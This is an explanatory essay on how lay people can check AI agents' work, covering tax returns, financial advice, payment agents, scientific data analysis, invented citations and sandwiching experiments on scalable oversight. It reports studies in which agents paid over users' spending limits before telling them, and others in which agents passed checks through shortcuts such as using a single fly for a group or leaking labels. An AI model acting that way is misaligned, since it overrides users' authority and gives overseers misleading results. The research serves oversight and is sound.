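Suppose the trader's business account held $4,200 at the start of the year and $16,800 at the end. The statements show $61,500 coming in, including a $3,000 loan from a relative, and $48,900 going out, including $26,500 that the trader withdrew to live on. That leaves $58,500 in sales and $22,400 in business spending.

*Reconciliation* means comparing two independent records and accounting for every difference between them. The trader can start by making sure that no statement is missing. The opening balance plus the money in, minus the money out, should equal the closing balance:

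$$4{,}200 + 61{,}500 - 48{,}900 = 16{,}800$$

The next step is to compare the statements with the agent's return.

| | First draft | Second draft | Correct return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $56,100 | $58,500 | $58,500 |
| Deductible expenses | $24,200 | $22,400 | $18,120 |
| Profit | $31,900 | $36,100 | $40,380 |
| Unexplained difference in money in | $2,400 | $0 | $0 |
| Unexplained difference in money out | $1,800 | $0 | $0 |

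In the first draft, sales are $2,400 too low. The trader looks for a deposit of that size and finds that the agent left out a customer's payment for a dining table. Expenses are $1,800 too high. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, such as 1,800, so the trader looks for swapped digits and finds that the agent wrote $24,200 instead of $22,400.

The second draft matches the bank records to the dollar, but it is still wrong. The expenses include $4,000 for the new workbench and $3,600 for running the van. Suppose the tax rules require the trader to spread the cost of the workbench evenly over five years, and that 30% of the van's journeys were private. The trader can deduct only $800 for the workbench and $2,520 for the van this year. The second draft understates the profit by $4,280, slightly more than the $4,200 by which the first draft differed from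 the bank records. At a tax rate of 25%, the trader would pay $1,070 too little.

Reconciliation can't reveal a mistake in tax treatment, because the money did leave the account and the bank statement gives only the payment's date, amount and payee. The trader could still catch the error about the van by asking what share of private use the agent assumed. The trader would need to ask an accountant about the workbench, and can keep the bill down by asking only about the few expenses that would change the tax most.

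Bank records also miss cash sales and anything the trader bought for the business with a personal card. Two errors can cancel out in a total, so matching individual payments is safer than comparing only the sums.

### What tax benchmarks measure

Even the best models make many mistakes when they fill in a tax return directly. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, tested models on American tax returns that accountants had written as test cases. GPT-6 got 38% of the returns entirely right by itself and 66% with web search. Claude Opus 5.5 got 40% and 64%. When the company Column Tax introduced the benchmark in *TaxCalcBench* (2025), the best model got less than a third of the returns right, with errors in tax tables, arithmetic and eligibility.

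Without web search, GPT-6 filled in 83.2% of the individual boxes correctly, but only 38% of its returns were correct. A tax form is a chain of calculations, up to 30 steps long in these tests. A mistake near the start can change every figure that depends on it, so a return can be mostly right and still give the wrong tax.

Han and colleagues got much better results when a model turned the tax rules into a program. The model wrote a small function for each box, based on the official instructions. The researchers ran the program on sample returns with known values, and the model rewrote any function that gave a wrong result. They then tested the finished program on other returns. GPT-6's program got 95% of them right before any corrections and 100% afterwards.

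The perfect score may not come from exactly the same test as the scores for models working directly, because the published percentages fit 40 returns for the programs and 50 for the models. The same method gave 85% with Claude Opus 5.5. The sample returns also exercised only 44% of the program's branches, so rules for unusual circumstances had less testing.

The trader can get much of the same benefit by having the agent sort the receipts, then entering the totals in ordinary tax software themselves. But the test cases supplied the taxpayer's information, so a perfect score doesn't show whether an agent would classify the workbench correctly from a receipt. The study also included no taxpayers, so it doesn't show how well people find errors in a return an agent prepared.

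### Releasing answers without review

A company that employs accountants can use their judgement in advance to decide which of an AI's answers may go out unreviewed. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a rule that works as follows:

1. One model, the generator, answers a question. Another model, the verifier, scores the answer from 0 to 1 and comments on it.
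2. If the score is below a threshold, the generator revises the answer. It has up to ten attempts.
3. In a trial, the company assigns each question at random to a threshold of 0.90, 0.95 or 1.00. Experts mark the answers that reach it as right or wrong.
4. A statistical test identifies the combinations of threshold and number of attempts that keep errors below the company's tolerance, which was 5% in the main experiment.
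5. The company adopts the approved combination that releases the most answers. Every question without a passing answer goes to a person. If the test approves nothing, people answer everything.

If the experts find $B$ errors among $R$ answers, the test calculates the probability of finding so few if the true error rate were 5%:

$$p = \sum_{k=0}^{B} \binom{R}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{R-k}$$

A small $p$ is evidence that the rule is safe. Because the company tests 30 combinations at once, it must require a smaller $p$ than it would for a single combination to keep the chance of approving any unsafe rule to 10%. With Cho and Sun's settings, a rule that allows all ten attempts needs about 88 evaluated answers to be approved if none is wrong, or 128 if one is.

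Cho and Sun tried this on questions about companies' financial reports, such as how fast a division's service sales grew in the year its product sales peaked. With 1,000 expert evaluations, the system released 2.50% of answers without review, and with 5,000 it released 24.17%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong.

These figures are averages over 30 repetitions. The AI itself did not improve. With 1,000 evaluations, no rule passed the test in 27 repetitions, and a rule that released 25% of answers passed in the other three. With 5,000 evaluations, that rule passed in 29 repetitions. It requires a perfect score from the verifier, which few answers get, so most of the first 1,000 evaluations gave no information about the rule.

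Cho and Sun released far more answers when they relied on the verifier alone, but they missed the target. They released any answer that scored at least 0.95 five times in a row, which was 76.9% of answers, and 5.7% of those were wrong. A company willing to accept 6% errors might reasonably prefer this method, but it would need expert evaluations to know that the error rate was about 6%.

The benefit for a lay user is good evidence that few of the released answers are wrong, though the user can't tell which ones. Getting that evidence takes a lot of expert time. If judging an answer takes as long as answering the question, 5,000 evaluations save time overall only after about 20,700 further questions, and experts still have to answer three quarters of those. The guarantee also applies only to similar questions and the same two models, so upgrading either model requires a new trial. On a harder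 set of questions, 800 evaluations were too few to approve any rule at the 5% tolerance.

The experiment involved no accountants. Cho and Sun used the benchmark's known answers in place of expert judgements, after correcting the grading with help from an AI. A sole trader could not run such a trial, but a company that sells tax software could.

### Following financial advice

Investors can check an adviser's arithmetic and fees, but they seem to be poor judges of whether the advice suits them. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025), people recruited at a university played investors with particular preferences. An AI adviser interviewed them and discussed four shares with them, and then they ranked the shares. The researchers scored each ranking against an expert's, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse.

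Rankings averaged 0.48 when the adviser had understood most of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it had not. They averaged 0.11 when the adviser had no information about preferences, so being misunderstood seems to have been worse than getting generic advice. Some misunderstandings arose because participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. Participants nevertheless rated the personalised and generic advisers about equally on six of seven questions, including trust and satisfaction.

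Only 60 people provided usable data, and the adviser was a small model from 2024. Current models should misunderstand people less often.

Style can affect people's judgement even when the advice is the same. In *Trustworthy FinAInce*, Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) gave 285 American adults financial recommendations written in the style of an AI, a professional planner or an online forum. People rated the planner's style as clearer and better reasoned than the AI's (by a third of a standard deviation) and as less likely to mislead or cause harm (by a quarter of one). The experiment didn't vary the quality of the advice, so it didn't measure how well people detect bad recommendations. But an agent can imitate a planner's style even when its advice is bad.

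People act on such advice, though usually only in part. In Choi, Kim and colleagues' *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 South Korean employees divided a hypothetical pension among 11 products, then saw one of two AI recommendations and could revise their choice. Both recommendations came from the same product data, but one was much riskier. After seeing the advice, 81% made changes, moving about halfway towards it on average. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's portfolios, so the risk they took depended partly on which one they saw. A short explanation of the advice made no detectable difference.

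Moving halfway to the AI's portfolio halves both the benefit of good advice and the harm of bad advice, but it doesn't help people tell which is which. People's own judgement was also unreliable. In the same experiment, 27% believed that their original portfolio offered both a higher return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true of only 3%.

There is a good case for following current models' financial advice. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, collected requests for financial advice from about 1,000 American adults, gave them to GPT-5.2 and simulated the effects of following its answers for life. In the simulation, most people built larger savings and held more diversified investments than they do now. The advice was weaker on how much to spend after losing a job and on rebalancing investments as prices change. The advice also depended on how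 people asked. A more detailed prompt improved the advice on spending but not on rebalancing.

AI may be especially useful as a second opinion on a suspicious offer. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) compared seven models with 1,201 lay people who advised on the same investments, some of them fraudulent. The models warned of fraud more consistently.

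Investors may overestimate their protection if AI gives them bad advice. The United Kingdom's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) does not regulate general-purpose AI tools, according to its *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* (2026), although it would probably regulate a tool built specifically for financial advice. The FCA surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* (2026) reports that 44% believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 38% thought it acceptable to invest based on AI output alone. About a third expected to be eligible for compensation if the advice went wrong, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA survey shows worrying misunderstandings about AI*.

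### Agents with a card

Checking a payment takes little expertise, but the trader has to do it before the money leaves. A transfer to the wrong account will appear on the next statement, but by then the recipient may have spent the money. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, warned in its 2026 oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority their users intended.

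*Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated world of shops, landlords and contractors. The agents could use an inbox, a calendar and a stored payment card, and another model played the user and answered the agents' questions. Some tasks were ordinary errands, while others were set up to tempt the agent to do something the user had not agreed to, such as contacting a stranger, revealing a private detail or paying more than the limit.

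The researchers work for Wajo, which makes one of the agents, Fo. They compared Fo with a version of Fo that lacked its safety checks, with the open-source agent OpenClaw, and with three models that had Fo's tools but only a one-sentence instruction.

| System | Errands completed | Trap runs without a violation | Runs over the spending limit | User's replies per trap run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 42% | 74% | 3 of 9 | Not recorded |
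| GLM 5.3 Flash | 50% | 59% | 3 of 9 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 72% | 3 of 9 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 75% | 3 of 9 | 0.42 |
| Fo without safety checks | 70% | 88% | 3 of 9 | 0.77 |
| Fo | 71% | 94% | 0 of 9 | 0.82 |

Fo's advantage on spending is weak evidence that checks outside the model help. The nine runs were three tasks repeated three times, so the difference could come from a single task. Even with no violations in nine runs, the true violation rate could plausibly be as high as 28%. The results across all the traps are better evidence, although Wajo designed both the test and the winning agent.

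In the transcripts, when shipping costs pushed a purchase over budget, Fo's software tended to stop at the checkout. A model with only the basic instruction paid and told the user afterwards, so its report was truthful but came too late for the user to prevent the payment.

Fo's safety checks hold some messages until the user approves them, so the result depends on the user's answers. The simulated user never got tired or distracted, but still made mistakes in 11% of its decisions. Real people may do much worse. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Fo also needed 0.42 replies per run on matched tasks where the right answer was always yes, which could add to approval fatigue.

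A payment limit works without the user's attention if the bank or card enforces it. In Olieslagers and colleagues' test, a limit covered the whole task and included fees, so two purchases of $150 would exceed a limit of $200. The trader can get the same effect by giving the agent a prepaid card with $200 on it and no access to the main account. The card won't stop the agent from paying the wrong supplier, so the trader should still approve each new payee and confirm the account number by calling the supplier on a phone number the trader already has.

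## Checking methods in scientific and data work

The furniture restorer can compare the agent's tax return with a bank statement, because the bank kept its own record of the same payments. A new scientific result usually has nothing to compare it with. If somebody already knew how well a tomato plant's condition in its second week predicts disease in its eighth, the biology student wouldn't need the analysis. Other scientists believe a result because of how the researcher got it, including which plants the researcher measured, which measurements they discarded and how they combined the rest. (Mathematics is a partial exception, because software can check some proofs line by line.)

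Passi and Singh distinguish between a *method*, an agreed way of doing a task so that others can trust or contest the result, and an agent's *working*, the steps it happened to take. The working may contain shortcuts that don't show in the final number. They found two examples in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks.

### One fly in place of the group

The laboratory had filmed fruit flies while a small light switched on and off, and software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame. The agent had to report how fast the flies moved with the light on and with it off. The laboratory averages each fly's speeds separately and then averages across the flies.

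Passi and Singh quote a description of an agent's result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The agent's figures were close enough to the known answer to pass, but when the team reviewed the run, they found that the agent had used a single fly to represent the whole group.

Some invented speeds, in millimetres per second, show how this can happen.

| Fly | Light off | Light on | Difference |
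|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 16 | +10 |
| B | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| C | 12 | 14 | +2 |
| D | 9 | 13 | +4 |
| Average of all four | 9.25 | 13 | +3.75 |

If the test accepts answers within 0.5 of the true averages, an agent that looks only at fly D passes on all three figures. If it had looked only at fly A, it would have reported that the light makes flies much faster, and with only fly B, that the light slows them slightly.

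The shortcut is a problem even when the agent picks fly D, because it hides how much the flies differ. With differences ranging from −1 to +10, the 95% confidence interval for the average effect runs from about −3.6 to +11.1, so these four flies don't show that the light has an effect. If the agent copies fly D's speeds into every row, every fly shows the same difference and the effect looks certain.

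A lay supervisor could catch this error by asking for the intermediate table, with one row per fly. The student can ask for a table with one row per plant and check that it has 300 rows. Asking for the table is better than asking for an explanation, since Passi and Singh warn that a model's account of its own steps can be incomplete or wrong. But the student has to know that the analysis should treat each plant separately, and the laboratory's team knew to treat each fly separately only because that was their normal practice.

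### Labels that slip by one frame

Another task was to work out when a walking fly's leg is on the ground and when it is swinging through the air. It has several steps:

1. Tracking software records the position of each leg tip in every video frame.
2. The agent turns the positions into speeds and smooths them, because the raw speeds are jagged.
3. It labels the leg as in the air when the speed is above 20 and on the ground when it is below.
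4. It keeps only the frames in which a second file shows the fly walking, because leg movements mean something else when a fly is grooming itself.

The frame numbers have to match throughout. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them without adjusting for this can shift every label by one frame.

| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
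|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 | 8 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 4 |
| Correct label | ground | ground | air | air | ground | ground |
| Shifted label | ground | ground | ground | air | air | ground |

Frames 3 and 5 now have the wrong label, but the leg still spends two frames in the air, so a summary of how long each step lasts would not change. The code runs without an error message, and a plot of two seconds of video looks normal.

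The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, quickly checked this kind of analysis by plotting the front-to-back positions of a fly's left and right front legs as two coloured lines. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so one line should rise while the other falls. If they rise together, an early step has gone wrong. For example, the agent may have plotted the wrong body part.

Looking at the plot takes seconds, but devising it required knowledge of how flies walk and of what the tracking software records. The plot also doesn't reveal the shifted labels, because its lines show the positions from step 1, which still alternate when the labels shift at a later step. To find the shift, someone would have to compare labels with speeds at a few frames, which they would probably do only if they knew that the two languages count differently. Observation, one of Passi and Singh's four conditions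 of oversight, is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what to check.

The student is better placed than the tenant here, because she knows something about plants. A graph showing most plants shrinking between the second week and the eighth would look wrong to any biologist. This kind of knowledge helps much more with errors in the data than with errors in the statistics.

### A worked example of label leakage

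An accuracy of 94% may be a sign of trouble. Suppose nobody recorded which of the student's plants were diseased in week eight. The agent needs an outcome to predict, so it invents a rule that a plant with three or more yellow leaves in week two counts as diseased in week eight. It then trains a model to predict this "disease" from the week-two measurements, including the number of yellow leaves.

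| Plant | Yellow leaves, week 2 | Agent's label for week 8 | Model's prediction | True state, week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | diseased | diseased | healthy |
| 2 | 4 | diseased | diseased | diseased |
| 3 | 3 | diseased | diseased | healthy |
| 4 | 2 | healthy | healthy | diseased |
| 5 | 1 | healthy | healthy | healthy |
| 6 | 0 | healthy | healthy | healthy |

The model matches the agent's labels for all six plants, but it matches the truth for only three, which is no better than tossing a coin. This error is called *label leakage*, because the model has been given the information from which the outcome was built. Write $x$ for the week-two measurements, $g(x)$ for the agent's rule, $f(x)$ for the model's prediction and $y$ for the plant's true state. The notebook reports

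$$P(f(x) = g(x))$$

while the student needs to know

$$P(f(x) = y)$$

and the two can be completely unrelated. Testing the model on plants that it hasn't seen, which is the usual safeguard against overconfident models, doesn't help, because the agent's rule produced their labels too.

If the agent flips 6% of the labels at random to make the data look realistic, a model that has recovered the rule will score about 94%, which looks less suspicious than 100%. That figure comes from the agent's own code and is not evidence about tomatoes.

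### Twenty professionals and a missing column

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals at a large technology company a task in which this error is easy to make. Five each were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers. They had 30 minutes to use GitHub Copilot's agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. They had to submit a notebook, a document that combines code, results and text.

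The data described employees' working habits but didn't record who had left. The written instructions pointed this out and told participants to construct or simulate the missing outcome. When the researchers gave the agent the instructions and accepted its first attempt, it built the outcome from columns it then used as predictors, and reported an accuracy of about 90% or more.

Fifteen participants got as far as a trained model. Eleven of these models had label leakage, and none of the 11 participants noticed. Only two participants recognised or deliberately avoided the problem, and both were data scientists.

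Ma and colleagues classed eight participants as experts and 12 as novices, based on the participants' own ratings of their experience and skills in data science. They graded each notebook for completeness (whether it had the four required parts) and validity (whether it handled the missing outcome and avoided common mistakes). They also scored how well participants understood the model they had just made.

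| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the full analysis and produced example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain what the model used to make predictions | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Trained models with label leakage | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Could not say whether the data recorded who had left | 3 of 8 | 5 of 12 |

Novices' notebooks were 14.6% more complete on average. Two novices produced models without leakage, probably by luck, since no novice noticed any circularity.

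Expertise helped only when people applied it. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. Those with low scores had mostly left the agent to work alone, and one handed the job to three subagents and ran out of time before reviewing the output.

Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their output afterwards (rank correlation $\rho = 0.68$) and more satisfied with using AI ($\rho = 0.53$), but their notebooks were no more complete or valid. If a manager asks an employee how sure they are of an analysis, the answer may therefore reflect the employee's attitude to AI more than the quality of the analysis.

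### Reviews that missed the error

Some participants tried to check the work. One had agents criticise each other, and another asked the agent whether the prototype included everything the instructions required. Both finished with complete notebooks but missed the leakage. The second participant had asked about completeness, so even a truthful "yes" would not have shown whether the model was valid.

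Careful reading wasn't enough to ensure valid work either. Two designers read much of the agent's output, one of them trying to go line by line, but their notebooks each scored 38% for validity. One of the designers admitted not understanding the output well enough to find problems in it, but kept reading.

AI review may not solve this problem. Ma and colleagues used a language model to suggest grades for the notebooks, and the human graders changed 15 of its 160 scores. Most of the changes concerned the validity of the model in the notebook, where the AI grader sometimes missed the leakage.

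Participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed notebook without AI. Most noticed most of the errors stated in the text. For example, 70% objected that an analysis of who used Copilot had left out the people who didn't use it. But nobody noticed that the notebook reported correlations of around −0.005, which is practically zero, and then explained what a negative correlation would mean. Someone with little expertise can catch this kind of error by comparing each sentence in a report with the number it describes, as long as they know roughly what the number measures.

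To check for label leakage, the student could ask the agent to list the columns it used to build the outcome and, separately, the columns it used to predict it. If a column appears in both lists, the accuracy figure is worthless. The overlap can be harder to see when one column includes another under a different name. In the data Ma and colleagues used, total collaboration hours include hours spent in meetings, so an outcome built from one could leak through the other.

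### Finishing the work or understanding it

The participants who understood their work best had usually finished less of it. The seven with the highest understanding scores completed 30% of their notebooks on average, while the other eleven whom Ma and colleagues could score completed 76%. Two designers completed every part of the task and scored zero on understanding. Another designer spent the session asking questions, such as what "right-censoring" means in statistics. That designer built almost nothing and couldn't recall the details afterwards.

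The same pattern appears in how participants divided the work. Those who kept more decisions for themselves tended to have less complete notebooks ($\rho = -0.59$) but understood them better ($\rho = 0.73$). Novices also tended to overestimate their involvement. Seven of the 12 had described themselves as more hands-on than they were, and none as less. However, they were describing their usual work, and this task was unfamiliar.

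Some of the trade-off may come from the study's design. The test covered only the steps each participant reached, so those who built less may have had an easier test. The time limit also forced people to choose between finishing their notebooks and understanding them. The company had used the same task to hire data scientists and gave candidates several days, without AI. With a week, the participants might have done both.

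Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses for larger studies, which seems right for 20 people from one company doing one task with one agent. The difference in validity between experts and novices could easily be due to chance, and participants rated their own expertise. Claude has improved since Sonnet 4.6, and a newer model might refuse to invent an outcome or at least warn that the accuracy is meaningless. The leakage result is still striking because the instructions had told all participants about the missing column.

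For the student, an unfinished analysis may be better than a complete one with a meaningless model, since nobody will mistake the unfinished one for a result. Several participants kept track of their work by going in small steps. One data scientist started with a simple version and gave the agent more freedom later. The student could have the agent stop and show its definition of "diseased" before it trains anything. A biologist can judge whether three yellow leaves in week two is a sensible definition of disease in week eight.

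### Invented references in scientific papers

Checking whether a paper's references exist requires no knowledge of its methods, but many authors evidently don't do it. Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked 97.1 million references and found 4,046 invented ones in 2,810 papers, according to *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* from Columbia Nursing, Topaz's own school. One paper had 18 invented references out of 30.

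*Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) describes an audit in which about one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

The true share of invented references is probably higher. The audit covered only references with an identifying number, which left out more than a fifth of the total, and an invented paper is less likely to have such a number. Practical Neurology notes that the audit estimated how often the references it flagged were in fact invented, but not how many invented references it missed. The audit also could not determine the cause, which might be careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct or "paper mills" that sell fake research.

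Yin's audit, the source of the estimate of 147,000 invented references in 2025, measured the share of references that matched nothing in the main databases and subtracted the share that had matched nothing before ChatGPT. For PubMed Central, the archive that Topaz's team also used, this gave 0.27% of references by August 2025. At about 51 references per paper, that is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 57 per 10,000 in early 2026. Most of the gap probably comes from references without identifying numbers. But Yin's estimate would also include anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, so the true rate may be somewhere between the two.

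Expert review removes few invented references. Yin's audit estimates that 78.8% of them pass the moderators of arXiv, a large archive of papers not yet peer-reviewed. When biology preprints containing invented references later appeared in journals, 85.3% of those references remained. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team did their audit.

Computer scientists have the same problem. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent meeting. Badalova and Mayr report that one of these conferences, ACL, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers in 2026.

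The rise in invented references may not have lasted. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried a headline on 28 November suggesting that they "may be a thing of the past". That would fit the recent fall in new court cases. Most of the figures above describe papers that people wrote with older models.

Some errors come from tasks that look clerical. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) describes a commentary on the ageing brain that the journal *PNAS* retracted in July 2026. The commentary's authors had a list of PubMed IDs, the numbers that identify papers in the main index of medical research, and asked Microsoft Copilot to turn them into formatted references. Most of the published references could not be found in any public database. The authors could have caught this by typing the numbers into PubMed.

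A manual check can also fail. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, about using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking every citation, knowing that chatbots invent references. The journal's editor still found an invented one, which gave Topaz the idea for the audit.

Software is more thorough but raises many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr tested five free checkers on 104 references, 33 of which were invented or had serious errors. The most sensitive checker, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. By the odds formula for approvals, a pass from RefChecker lowers the odds that a reference is faulty by about 94%. The checker is worth using even if the student must look up half of the good references by hand, because each lookup takes only a minute or two.

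A paper can cite real references and still describe them wrongly. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that write scientific papers. Newer agents audited a paper that an early version of the group had written. All nine references were real, though one had the wrong year. The audit found that the paper had misdescribed two of them and had presented several hypotheses as findings. None of these errors affected a number, so checking the calculations could not have revealed them. For example, the paper said that a technique called MentorNet selects training examples with small errors, when it actually learns how much weight to give each example. The student could read the abstract of the MentorNet paper, but would need some knowledge of machine learning to see that the description was wrong.

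## Sandwiching experiments: non-experts with a model's help

A supervisor who knows too little to judge a model's answer can try to learn more from the model itself. The biology student could ask the agent what MentorNet does, ask again in a new conversation and compare the replies. The tenant could ask for the strongest argument against the filing's main defence. In ordinary use it is hard to tell whether this helps, because nobody tells them which replies were right. Scalable oversight researchers therefore test such methods on questions that experts can already answer.

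### Experts who only grade

The usual design is sandwiching, which Zhou and colleagues used to test their tree of questions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed it in a 2021 essay. The name refers to the model's ability, which lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without asking the experts for help or reading anything the experts have written. The experts then grade the result.

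Cotra's example was medical advice from GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Its training data included more medical research than any doctor could read, along with debunked studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training would try to make it give only sound advice, perhaps by accepting only answers that it gave consistently and backed with reasonable evidence. Doctors would then grade the advice.

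The full design is a cycle:

1. The non-experts apply a method of supervision until they are convinced that the model's work is good.
2. The experts grade the work and compare it with what the model produces under their own supervision.
3. If the work falls short, the researchers change the method and start again.

The eventual goal is a method that non-experts can apply correctly at the first attempt, without experts, and with good reason to believe that it worked. The tenant, for example, will file only one answer and can't practise on graded ones.

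Most experiments use a more modest test, which is whether people with the model do better than both the people alone and the model alone. People with a good model can easily beat people alone by copying its answers. To beat the model alone, they have to correct more of its errors than they introduce.

### The first test

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran the first sandwiching experiment, at Anthropic. They simplified Cotra's design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the expert graders with multiple-choice questions that had known answers.

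Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. One asks for the legal name of a clause that restricts the size of building plots. The rest of the questions came from QuALITY, a set of questions about texts of around 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the text.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
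| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Combined vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People with the model beat the model's best score by about ten points on both tasks, though they stayed well below the experts.

On exam questions, many participants said they asked for definitions and single facts before asking for the answer, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. They also put each option to the model as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between because the model tended to stick to its earlier mistakes. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that contained the answer and searched the text for it, which made the answer a laborious claim.

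Cross-examination could also mislead them. One question was about which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment. The model told one participant that it was not the laissez-faire style and, in a new conversation, that it was not the authoritarian style. The participant chose "democratic", but the right answer was "authoritarian". Both replies had ruled that answer out, though they were inconsistent about which style had done worst, which was a warning sign.

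Talking to the model raised people's average confidence on exam questions from 54% to 80%, slightly above their accuracy of 75.4%. The four participants' combined vote was right on 81% of the 84 questions where its confidence reached the maximum of 99%.

The experiment had only five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues excluded one from each because those two, working alone, scored higher than the model, at 84% and 89%. This fits the design, which requires non-experts, but it also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants were shown the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not be. This probably had little effect, since their accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second half.

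### Knowledge that the model lacked

Bowman and colleagues thought that participants' questioning of the model had contributed to their success. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a simpler explanation for participants' success on the exam questions. Conversations that ended in a right answer averaged 4.52 messages from the participant, compared with 5.60 for those that ended in a wrong answer. Accuracy was highest when the participant sent no messages at all. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

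This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where nobody knew the texts beforehand.

The number of messages is weak evidence by itself, because a hard question would produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer. But a rough calculation shows that the simple strategy could account for the whole gain. Suppose that people know a share $k$ of the answers and guess among four options otherwise. Their score of 57.2% without the model then implies that $k$ is about 0.43. If the model is right with probability $m$ on every question, people who answer what they know and copy the rest will score

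$$T = k + (1-k)\,m$$

With $m = 0.572$, this gives 75.6%, close to the 75.4% that participants achieved. The match is partly luck, because people are sometimes wrong about what they know, and people and models tend to find the same questions easy. Still, participants could have reached their score without finding any flaws in what the model told them.

The gain over the model alone is

$$T - m = k\,(1-m)$$

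which shrinks as the model improves. It is 18 points for the model in the experiment and only two points for a model that is right 95% of the time. It can even become a loss. If people are right 90% of the time when they feel sure, they do harm by overruling a model that is right 95% of the time. And someone who knows none of the answers gains nothing over copying, however good or bad the model is.

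For the tenant, $k$ is close to zero on questions of law. It is much higher on questions about what happened in the flat, and this part of the gain should last, because only the tenant knows those facts.

### Two tests on harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that most people know nothing about: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. The researchers picked questions so that the model got exactly three quarters of them right, and told participants it was right most of the time but not always.

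Many earlier experiments used *consultancy*, in which a model argues for an answer assigned by the researchers, which is wrong half the time. A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50%, the same as guessing, so a rival method can look better without being very good. Debate between two models has beaten consultancy in several experiments. Recchia and colleagues used *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it gives when asked directly. This is closer to ordinary use. It is also harder to beat, because a judge who always agrees scores 75%. They knew of no published experiment in which any method had helped human judges beat open consultancy by a leading model.

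In the preliminary experiment, 192 people each answered four questions with help from talking to GPT-3.5, spending about seven minutes on each question. They were right 55% of the time before consulting it and 71% afterwards, significantly below GPT-3.5's own 75%. Half of the participants first read short arguments by the model for both answers. They scored 73%, not reliably different from the model's score, while the other half scored 69%, significantly below it. The difference between the two groups was not reliable.

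Each participant faced one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly, a detection rate of 37.5%. Participants wrongly answered about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had got right, a false rejection rate of about 18%. By the odds formula for approvals, a participant's agreement with the model lowered the odds of error by about 24%. Participants could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but they would have answered more questions correctly by copying the model.

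The reason is that right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one. When a supervisor replaces each rejected answer with the only alternative, supervision raises accuracy only if

$$\frac{d}{f} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $d$, $f$ and $p$ are again the detection rate, the false rejection rate and the share of right answers. With $p = 0.75$, the detection rate must be more than three times the false rejection rate, and here it was about twice as high. With a model that is right 95% of the time, it would have to be 19 times as high. A supervisor who can pass a doubtful answer to an expert faces a much easier test, since rejecting a right answer then costs only the expert's time.

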